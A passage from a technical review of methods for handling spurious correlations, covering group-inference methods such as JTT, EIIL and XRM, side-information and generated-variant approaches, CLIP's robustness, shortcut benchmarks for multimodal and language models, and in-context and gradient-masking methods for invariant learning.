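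The representation also does not always contain the right features. On MetaShift, another image dataset with misleading context, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 61.3% to 72.8%, but a method that also changed the representation reached 81.7%.

The last layer must be retrained on examples the network hasn't already fitted, because memorised minority examples would produce almost no loss to learn from. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen (2022) therefore trains the representation on one part of the training set and retrains the last layer on another, and reports that this compares favourably with Group DRO.

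### Groups inferred from a network's mistakes

Labelling the background of every picture is expensive, and people can label only the shortcuts they have thought of. Several methods therefore use a first network's mistakes as a substitute for group labels. If that network relies on the background, most of its mistakes will be birds on the wrong background.

*Just Train Twice* (JTT) is the simplest of these methods. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proceed as follows:

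1. Train a network with ERM, but stop before it can memorise the exceptions.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a second network on the full dataset, with each of those examples repeated many times.

On Waterbirds, the collected mistakes included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). These made up 19% of the mistakes, compared with 1.2% of the training set. The second network reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%, against 72.6% for ERM. Replacing every mistake with another picture from the same group lowered the accuracy by less than a point, so the mix of groups matters, not the particular pictures. Some of the gain comes from balancing the classes, because waterbirds on water were also overrepresented among the mistakes, and removing them lowered worst-group accuracy by 6 points.

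*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL) builds environments instead of repeating examples. It also starts from an ERM network, which Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, call the reference model:

1. Train the reference model on the pooled data and freeze it.
2. Give each training example a probability of belonging to the first of two environments. Adjust these probabilities to make the reference model's IRMv1 penalty as large as possible.
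3. Train a new network on the two environments with IRM or Group DRO.

If the reference model uses only the spurious feature, the best partition has one environment for the examples where that feature agrees with the label and another for the rest. On Colored MNIST, this is the ideal partition described above. EIIL scored 68.4% on the reversed test colours without source labels, while IRM scored 65.5% with the original environments. On Waterbirds, EIIL combined with Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%.

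Both methods still depend on group labels, though less visibly, for tuning. Training of the first network has to stop when it relies on the shortcut but has not memorised the exceptions. Liu and colleagues found that point by measuring worst-group accuracy on validation pictures with group labels. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%, below that of ERM. Few labels are needed, though. JTT did as well with 119 validation pictures as with the full set, and reached 76.0% with half as many. Creager and colleagues mostly reused settings that earlier researchers had found with such validation data, and acknowledge that this gives an optimistic view.

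*Cross-risk minimisation* (XRM), by Pezeshki and colleagues, tries to remove this dependence. They describe the aim as "unshuffling" the pool:

1. Divide the training data at random into halves, and train one of two "twin" networks on each.
2. For every example, look at the prediction of the twin that hasn't trained on it. If this twin confidently contradicts the label, replace the label with its prediction. With two classes and a confidence of $p$, do so with probability $2p-1$.
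3. Continue training on the altered labels, so that the twins rely more and more on the shortcut.
4. Repeat with different settings and keep the twins that end with the most altered labels.
5. Put an example in one environment if either twin gets its original label wrong, and in the other if both get it right. Combine these environments with the class labels to form groups, and train a final network with Group DRO.

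The random halves ensure that one twin can't have memorised a given example, so a wrong prediction is better evidence that the example contradicts the shortcut. The halves aren't used as environments. Counting altered labels in step 4 takes the place of validation with group labels.

The table shows worst-group accuracy from the comparison by Pezeshki and colleagues, some of which they took from earlier work.

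| Method | Waterbirds, tuned with group labels | Waterbirds, tuned without | CelebA, tuned with group labels | CelebA, tuned without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.1% | 70.4% | 56.8% | 63.3% |
| EIIL | 78.7% | 64.5% | 77.8% | 41.7% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 71.2% | 81.1% | 48.3% |
| XRM with Group DRO | – | 86.1% | – | 88.5% |

Without group labels for tuning, EIIL does worse than pooled training on both datasets, and JTT does worse on CelebA. XRM comes close to Group DRO with human group labels, which scored 88.0% and 88.7% on the two datasets. Across these and two text datasets, XRM averaged 79.4%, compared with 81.4% for human labels. BAM, another method that doesn't use group labels, averaged 79.8%.

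On Colored MNIST, Group DRO scored 10.2% with the original environments and 69.5% with those from XRM, a difference due entirely to the partition. The gains were small on DomainBed, where few shortcuts seem to do harm. On the four smaller datasets that Pezeshki and colleagues used, CORAL averaged 69.5% with XRM's environments and 69.8% with the recorded ones, while ERM averaged 68.5%.

### When the mistakes single out the wrong feature

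All these methods assume that the first network learns the shortcut rather than the stable feature. In the standard version of Colored MNIST, 25% of the labels are wrong and colour is the better predictor. A first network that follows colour makes its mistakes where colour is misleading. If only 10% of the labels are wrong, the digit matches the label for 90% of the images and colour still for 85%. The best classifier on the pooled data then follows the digit, and its mistakes are the images with wrong labels. The table shows how often each feature matches the label in the two inferred environments.

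| Feature | 25% noise, first network right | 25% noise, first network wrong | 10% noise, first network right | 10% noise, first network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 75% | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Colour | 100% | 0% | 85% | 85% |

With 10% noise, the digit looks completely unstable and colour looks perfectly stable. An invariant learner that accepted this partition would discard the digit and score 10% when the test colours reverse. The pooled classifier whose mistakes defined the partition would have scored 90%. Inferring environments can therefore produce a bad model where pooling would have produced a good one, and the training data can't be used to detect the failure.

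In this calculation the change happens at 15% noise, where the two features predict equally well. The change was more gradual in real networks when Creager and colleagues varied the noise. Above 20%, EIIL matched or beat IRM with the original environments. Between 10% and 20% it did worse than IRM but better than ERM, and below 10% it failed while ERM did well. The delay is probably due to simplicity bias, since colour is easier to learn than the digit. EIIL worked at every noise level when Creager and colleagues replaced the reference model with a rule that used only colour, but writing that rule requires already knowing what the shortcut is.

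XRM has a different weakness. Its altered labels push the twins towards the feature that is easier to learn, even if that feature predicts less well. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this on four versions of Colored MNIST. The stable feature was either the digit or the colour, and it matched the training labels either less often than the other feature (75% against 85%) or more often (85% against 75%).

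| Stable feature | Fits the training labels | ERM | XRM with Group DRO | Best possible with the stable feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Less often | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Digit | More often | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Colour | Less often | 75% | 40% | 75% |
| Colour | More often | 85% | 57% | 85% |

XRM wins the comparison whenever the stable feature is the digit rather than the colour, and loses it otherwise. Its results support the assumption that shortcuts are easier to learn than stable features in Waterbirds and CelebA, but researchers chose those datasets because they contain such shortcuts.

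### What the pool cannot reveal

In the table above, the first and last rows have the same pooled training data. Lin and colleagues used this pair to show that no method can succeed on both from inputs and labels alone. Their two accounts of how the data arose are:

- The digit is stable and fits the label 75% of the time. Colour fits it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
- Colour is stable and fits the label 85% of the time. The digit fits it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

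With environments of equal size, both accounts give the same pool:

| Features that fit the label | Share of the pool |
|---|---|
| Digit and colour | 63.75% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Digit only | 11.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

Any algorithm that receives only the pooled data must treat the two cases alike, so it will be wrong about which feature is stable in at least one of them. More data would only make the estimates of the four shares more precise. Lin and colleagues proved more generally that, for a pooled distribution with stable and spurious features, a different process can generate the same distribution but have some of those spurious features as stable ones.

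They also trained networks on both datasets. The figures are accuracies in a test environment where the unstable feature fits the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Digit stable | Colour stable |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Only IRM did well on both, because it was the only method that had the source labels. Once those labels are discarded, no algorithm can replace them without making an assumption, which is a stronger argument for keeping them than any benchmark score. The assumption may well be reasonable, and Lin and colleagues ask only that researchers state it openly.

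A source column is not the only information that can help. Lin and colleagues also consider a record $Z$ that comes with each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. Their method, also called ZIN, learns a function $\rho$ that assigns examples to $K$ environments on the basis of $Z$ alone. The network and the partition have opposite goals:

$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\;\max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\; R(\omega,\Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(\omega,\Phi) - R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\big].$$

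Here $R$ is the loss on all the data, $R_k$ is the part of that loss from environment $k$, $\omega$ is the shared classifier on the representation $\Phi$, and $\omega_k$ is a classifier for environment $k$ only. The bracket measures how much an environment would gain from having its own classifier. The method chooses the partition to make these gains large and the representation to bring them to zero.

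This works if $Z$ adds nothing about the label once the stable features are known, but does reveal changes in every spurious feature. Lin and colleagues proved that, under some further assumptions, the two conditions are together necessary and sufficient for their method to select the right features. The time of day is a good candidate if it affects the background of a photograph but not what the animal is. A direct cause or effect of the label is a bad candidate, as the split by colour showed. The conditions also rule out the label itself and a free choice of environment for each example, which is how EIIL makes its partition. Nobody can fully check the conditions from the data, because that requires knowing the stable features, so choosing $Z$ depends on knowledge of the subject.

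Side information can be useful even when it is indirect, but a single arbitrary annotation may not help. In a simulation where the spurious correlation changed halfway through a period, ZIN used only the time of each example as side information. In one setting, its accuracy in the worst test environment was 85.4%, compared with 85.5% for IRM with the true division and 16.8% for EIIL. On CelebA, Lin and colleagues made smiling correlate with gender in the training data and withheld the gender labels. With one other annotation as $Z$, ZIN's worst-case accuracy was 47.6%, no better than ERM's. With seven, including age and glasses, it was 67.3%, compared with 75.0% for IRM with gender labels.

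A third experiment classified land cover from satellite data, with Africa as the new environment. ERM scored 58.3% there, while ZIN scored 66.1% with location as $Z$ and 62.5% with climate as $Z$. Lin and colleagues attribute ZIN's lower score with climate to the fact that climate variables themselves carry information about land cover, which violates the condition on stable features. On familiar regions, ERM outperformed ZIN by almost four points.

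### Generating variants instead of dividing the data

Someone who knows that the background is irrelevant can also change it directly. Yadav and colleagues do this with image generators, in these steps:

1. Use a detection model and a segmentation model to find the bird and cut it out.
2. Have a diffusion model, which generates images from text, paint four new backgrounds around the same bird, such as a lake, a mountain or a forest.
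3. Train the representation to give similar features to two pictures of the same bird on different backgrounds, and different features to pictures of different birds.
4. Add a classifier and fine-tune the network, first with equal weights for all groups and then with Group DRO.

Each set of pictures is close to an intervention on the background, much like the reworded questions in GQA. Every bird now appears in several places, so the network doesn't have to compare sources to infer that the background is unreliable.

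| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| Group DRO | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
| Retraining the last layer | 92.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% |
| Diffusion Driven Balancing (2025) | 88.4% | 78.2% | 80.9% |
| Yadav and colleagues | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

These are worst-group accuracies, averaged over three runs. On Waterbirds and NICO++, the new method's lead over retraining the last layer is far smaller than the variation between runs. Its lead on MetaShift is clearer. The new method also uses group labels in training. Last-layer retraining doesn't need them, and neither does Diffusion Driven Balancing, which also generates pictures. When Yadav and colleagues skipped step 3 and just trained on the generated pictures, accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.5% to 89.6%. As with the reworded questions, recording which variants belong together helped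 more than adding them to the pool.

Generated variants avoid the impossibility result because the person who designs them decides what counts as irrelevant. This works for a picture of a bird in front of a lake, because a segmentation model can separate the bird from the lake. It would be much harder for the breast MRI scans, where the researchers could not see the shortcut.

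## Do large pretrained models still need environments?

It may be unnecessary to generate new backgrounds if the training set already contains them. Photographs on the web show cows in meadows, in barns and on beaches, so a model trained on hundreds of millions of them should be less likely to rely on grass to recognize a cow. Such models are trained on pooled data. If they remain accurate in new conditions, the variety in that data may provide the robustness that Arjovsky and colleagues sought from separate environments.

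### CLIP and the variety of its training data

OpenAI's CLIP gave this idea its first strong support. It learned from 400 million web images and their accompanying texts, using a contrastive loss, which makes the features of each image similar to those of its own text and different from those of other texts. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cow" and picks the closest. Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a later reproduction of the ImageNet test set, but CLIP lost only 6.

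Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause. They measured *effective robustness*,

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ImageNet}}(f)\big),$$

where $\beta$ is the trend that ImageNet-trained models follow. A model has positive effective robustness if it lies above the line that Miller and colleagues described. The size of the training set was an unlikely cause, since more data of the same kind only moves a model along that line.

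To test the role of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They used CLIP's method to train one network on the pictures and these texts, and trained another on the usual class labels. Both networks followed the same line, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from CLIP's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness. Varying the prompts in over a hundred experiments didn't explain CLIP's advantage either, and contrastive training on ImageNet pictures alone brought little or no benefit.

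Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping a varied set of images and removing most of the language. They pretrained a network on almost 15 million captioned Flickr photographs without using the captions, then trained it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, against 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP's method on the full captioned set. Its effective robustness was similar. They concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training distribution. Language helps indirectly, because captions let a model learn from images that nobody has labelled.

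None of these models compared environments, so the result supports pooling, provided the pool is varied. However, Fang and colleagues swapped whole datasets and did not vary diversity on its own, so the claim that diversity is what matters remains an interpretation. The measure may also make CLIP look better than it is. The ImageNet test set comes from the same distribution as the other models' training data but not CLIP's, so CLIP's drop may be smaller partly because it never had that advantage.

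### Shortcuts that remain

A varied pool can still contain strong correlations. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for them in models that answer questions about images. Nobody could search the enormous training sets of these models for every possible shortcut, so they worked backwards from mistakes:

1. Collect the questions that GPT-4o got wrong in four existing benchmarks, which came to 11,225 out of 55,911.
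2. Ask GPT-4o, and then human annotators, which of these errors a misleading feature could explain. This left 194.
3. For each, generate ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. For example, the weather is sunny in every picture, but in half of them someone holds an umbrella.
4. Keep the question if the feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 points in at least one of three models.

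The result was 124 shortcuts, such as mistaking a person walking with ski poles for a skier. Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on the original photographs, on the generated pictures with the misleading feature, and on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks.

| Model | Original photographs | Generated pictures | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
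| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

The first column exaggerates the problem, because the questions were selected from GPT-4o's errors. The results for o3, o4-mini and Claude on the generated pictures are better evidence, since none of these models was used in the selection. They still scored 30 to 41 points lower than on ordinary questions. Some of that gap may come from the pictures being artificial, which the ordinary questions don't control for. The test also can't measure how common such errors are, since only 124 shortcuts remained from almost 56,000 questions. Newer models have replaced all those in the table, so the scores describe the systems of early 2025.

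Warning the models helped somewhat. Prompting GPT-4o to describe potentially misleading features and then answer without relying on them raised its accuracy on the generated pictures from 42.9% to 58.1%. Fine-tuning on other shortcuts helped much more. Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on the generated pictures for most of the shortcuts, and its accuracy on photographs with shortcuts it had not seen rose from 35.2% to 78.4%.

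This was ordinary training on pooled examples, with no penalty for differences between environments. But the held-out fifth contains only about 25 shortcuts, and overall performance fell by 14%. Yang and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign that models rely on shortcuts for their usual accuracy. A simpler possible explanation is that the model learned to distrust obvious answers, because they were wrong in every training picture. Random guesses with inverted frequencies did well on VQA-CP in much the same way.

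Broad pretraining also offers limited protection if the later fine-tuning data are narrow. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models already trained on about 3 trillion tokens (pieces of words). The new data stated facts about people, places, organisations and creative works. Each type of fact, such as the country of a place, had its own *syntactic template*, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. The wording was vague, along the lines of "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y", so that only the grammar would indicate the type of fact.

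At test time, Shaib and colleagues changed the words or used the template of another type of fact. The table gives the share of correct completions for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

| Change to the wording | Usual template | Template of another type |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same grammar | 13% | 24% |
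| Paraphrase with different grammar | 84% | 50% |

Substituting antonyms should have changed the answer but made almost no difference, while changing the template cut the model's accuracy by more than half. The model doesn't rely on grammar alone, since it did badly when random words filled the usual template. The smaller versions, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, showed a similar drop between templates, so scale didn't remove the shortcut.

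In the fine-tuning experiment, the link between template and type of fact was total, like the link in the breast MRI experiment. Shaib and colleagues also tested models without further fine-tuning, on tasks from a public instruction-tuning collection. On sentiment classification of short messages, OLMo-2-7B fell from 85% to 48% when a template from another task replaced the usual one and synonyms replaced some of its words. On a task of inference between sentences, it fell from 61% to 46%, while Llama 4 Maverick fell only from 84% to 81%. Llama's sentiment scores rose with some changes and fell with others, and all are close to multiples of a sixth or a ninth, which suggests a very small number of test prompts. The evidence for a widespread problem is therefore weaker than the fine-tuning experiment suggests. Shaib and colleagues recommend more varied grammar within each subject, which is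 a way to improve the pooled data without dividing it.

Newer models can also infer links that the prompt doesn't support, according to Mai, Shao and colleagues' *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026). They compared nine models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, with 100 people per task. In one task, the prompt described 18 good and 8 bad actions by members of one community, and 9 good and 4 bad actions by members of another. The proportions are equal, but most of the models chose a teammate from the larger community significantly more than half the time. People showed the same preference, but less strongly.

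Mai and colleagues treat an even split as the neutral answer, which is questionable. Someone who initially considers every proportion of good actions equally likely should expect 67.9% good actions from the first community and 66.7% from the second, because there is more evidence about the first. A careful reasoner who has to choose would therefore always pick the first community, which is larger. In any case, the task tests reasoning about a given list, so it provides little evidence about shortcuts learned from pooled training data.

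### An environment as context

Large models have another ability that matters here. They can adjust to examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called *in-context learning*. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, used it to bring source information back into prediction. IRM tries to remove whatever is specific to an environment, whereas their method, *in-context risk minimisation* (ICRM), lets the model work out which environment it is in:

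1. Pick a training environment at random and draw a sequence of examples from it.
2. Have a transformer predict each label from the current input and the earlier inputs in the sequence. The earlier labels stay hidden.
3. Update the network to reduce the sum of the losses, and return to step 1.

At test time, inputs from a new environment arrive one by one, and the earlier ones serve as context. Training still randomizes the order of the environments and of the examples within them, but each sequence contains examples from only one environment.

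A handwriting example shows what the context adds. Suppose half of all writers put a crossbar on their 7s and an upstroke on their 1s. The other half write 1 as a plain vertical line and 7 without a crossbar, and their 7 looks exactly like the first group's 1. Given only this shape, a pooled classifier can do no better than guess. But one crossed 7 or one plain 1 elsewhere on the page shows which group the writer belongs to, and therefore which digit the shape is. Digits from other people would not help. If all ten digits are equally common, each earlier digit by the same writer has a one-in-ten chance of revealing the group, so there is a 93% chance that at least one of 25 earlier digits does.

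Gupta and colleagues proved a general version of this. Without context, the ideal ICRM predictor is the same as the pooled one. In a training environment $E$, as the number $t$ of earlier inputs $C_t$ grows,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} H(Y \mid X, C_t) = H(Y \mid X, E),$$

where $H$ is again the lowest achievable cross-entropy loss. The result assumes that the inputs eventually reveal everything relevant about the environment. For new environments the guarantee is narrower. It assumes Gaussian features, and the new environment has to resemble a training environment more than it resembles one with the two labels swapped.

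Context from the same environment can also help a model find an invariant relation that it would miss with pooling alone. Suppose a patient's outcome is the sum of a blood value, the average age at the patient's hospital (in suitable units) and some noise. A pooled regression receives only the blood value and the patient's own age. Let blood values, ages within a hospital and the hospitals' average ages all have variance 1, and let blood value and age have a covariance of 0.5 within each hospital. The pooled regression gives the blood value a weight of 0.71, although its true weight is 1 in every hospital. A model that also sees the ages of other patients from the same hospital can estimate the average age and recover the right weight.

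This is close to the older statistical idea of letting a model's weights depend on context. Yao and colleagues proved that adapting the weights explicitly is equivalent to routing inputs implicitly, as large models do, when the loss is squared, the features are fixed and the last layer is linear. Both then amount to the same regression on joint features of input and context.

The decisive comparison in the experiments is between ICRM and a version of it whose training sequences mix examples from all environments. The table gives average accuracy in new environments. In the last two columns, the model had seen 100 unlabelled examples from the test environment.

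| Dataset | Environments | ERM | ICRM, no context | ICRM, 100 examples | Mixed training sequences, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | Writers | 79.3% | 78.7% | 87.8% | 80.9% |
| Rotated MNIST | Angles | 94.2% | 93.6% | 96.2% | 92.7% |
| Camelyon17 | Hospitals | 68.6% | 92.0% | 90.8% | 90.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | Image corruptions | 31.8% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 39.3% |

On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and letters, accuracy in the worst test environment was 70.6% when each writer's characters were kept in separate sequences, 62.9% when sequences mixed writers, and 59.0% with ERM. MNIST images have no writer labels, but on FEMNIST this information improved accuracy on writers the model had never seen. Separation also improved accuracy on Rotated MNIST, by 3.5 points.

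On the other two datasets, the source labels contributed nothing, since mixed sequences did just as well. Most of the gain over ERM appeared before the model saw any context. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training with context produces better features. The choice of network doesn't explain the gain, because ERM with the same transformer scored only 50.1% on Camelyon17. Chance may also have contributed on that dataset, where Miller and colleagues found a wide spread between networks.

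Unlike IRM, ICRM gives up no accuracy on familiar data for the sake of invariance, so choosing settings by accuracy on held-out training data doesn't automatically cancel its effect. But it needs a series of inputs that all come from the same environment, and Gupta and colleagues warn that such a model could "zoom in" on a harmful correlation that predicts well in certain environments.

### Source information in language-model pretraining

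Developers usually train language models on a mix of text from many sources, such as books, code and websites. Some methods keep part of the source information, but mostly for reasons other than robustness.

In-context pretraining, proposed by Shi and colleagues, places related documents next to each other so that earlier documents can help to predict later ones. This resembles ICRM's separate sequences, and the sequences themselves can still come in random order. But two articles on the same topic may come from sources with quite different conventions, and then the sequence mixes environments in the sense used here. In-context pretraining is meant to improve how the model uses its context, not its accuracy under a specified shift.

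Gao and colleagues (2025) condition the model on metadata such as a document's web address. The benefit they report is that the model needs less training data. In Lopez-Paz's example of a corpus that keeps repeating that Berlin is the capital of France, a model that sees the addresses could in principle also learn that the claim comes from one site. But the reduction in data doesn't show whether the model would then stop making the claim when no address is given.

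DoReMi uses source labels only to choose how much text to take from each source, with a worst-case objective like that of Group DRO. As Arjovsky and colleagues objected, such an objective does little more than reweight the sources, and no weighting makes a model ignore a shortcut that works in all of them. Reweighting is enough, though, for someone who only wants better proportions for a pool. The model may learn faster or do better on neglected sources, but neither would show that it has learned what stays stable in a new source. Gupta and colleagues suggest applying worst-case training across contexts as well, which could divide the data more finely than a list of sources does.

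### Invariance in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is a more practical stage for comparing environments, because the datasets are smaller and their makers can control them. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, applied the idea to *distillation*, in which a small "student" model learns from the worked solutions of a larger "teacher". They didn't look for environments in existing data but had the teacher, GPT-4.5, write them:

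1. Take 50,000 reasoning problems and reduce each to a graph of its logical steps.
2. Write four new problems with the same graph, one each in mathematics, medicine, law and science, with solutions.
3. Discard sets in which the logic doesn't match closely enough. This left 39,000 sets, or 156,000 problems.

The reasoning stays the same within a set while the subject changes, much like the reworded questions in GQA. During training, the student computes a separate gradient for each subject. For every parameter $j$, the method multiplies the average gradient by

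$$M_j = e^{-\tau V_j},$$

where $V_j$ is the variance of the four gradients and $\tau$ is 0.5. This is a gradual version of the AND-mask. Where the subjects agree, the parameter moves normally, and where they disagree, it moves less.

The student was LLaMA-2-7B, a small and old model by 2026 standards. The table gives its accuracy on the shifted version of ARB, a test of graduate-level reasoning.

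| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM baseline | 65.1% |
| IRM | 69.1% |
| V-REx | 69.8% |
| One subject only | 65.8% |
| Four subjects, unrelated problems grouped together, with the mask | 73.6% |
| Four subjects, no mask | 75.1% |
| Four subjects, AND-mask | 77.3% |
| Four subjects, gradual mask | 79.4% |

Cheng and colleagues report a gain of 14.3 points over ERM, but their own results don't support so large an effect from the mask. They describe the ERM baseline as training on the full dataset without its grouping, and their maskless version averages the gradients of the same four subjects. These procedures are nearly the same, yet their scores differ by ten points, and nothing explains the difference. If the maskless version is used as the pooled baseline, the mask adds 4.3 points. Going from one subject to four adds 9.3 points, so the variety of subjects contributed about twice as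 much as the mask's comparison of gradients.

Even the smaller gain needs replication, because the mask should have left almost every update unchanged. With $\tau=0.5$, it halves an update only when the variance reaches about 1.4. Gradients for single weights in large networks are usually far too small to produce that much variance, and the published algorithm has no step that rescales them. The result for unrelated problems is more plausible. The mask did worse than no mask there, as one would expect if the gradients conflicted on the reasoning as well as on the subject.

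The experiment also shows how a random split can inflate test accuracy. Cheng and colleagues normally kept all four versions of a problem on the same side of the split. When they assigned the versions separately, accuracy on the supposedly new problems rose from 79.4% to 89.2%, because the student had already been trained on the same logic in another subject. In this experiment, recording which problems belong together was more useful for avoiding a misleading test than for improving training.

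Reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training, pose a similar problem. They learn from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, and length can become a shortcut if the preferred answers are usually longer. Annotators or types of task could serve as environments if the link between length and preference varies among them. But the link may vary because some questions need longer answers, and a method that removes every unstable feature would then remove useful information. If all annotators favour length equally, comparing them won't reveal the shortcut. Pairs of answers with the same content at different lengths would test for it more directly, though someone would first have to suspect length.
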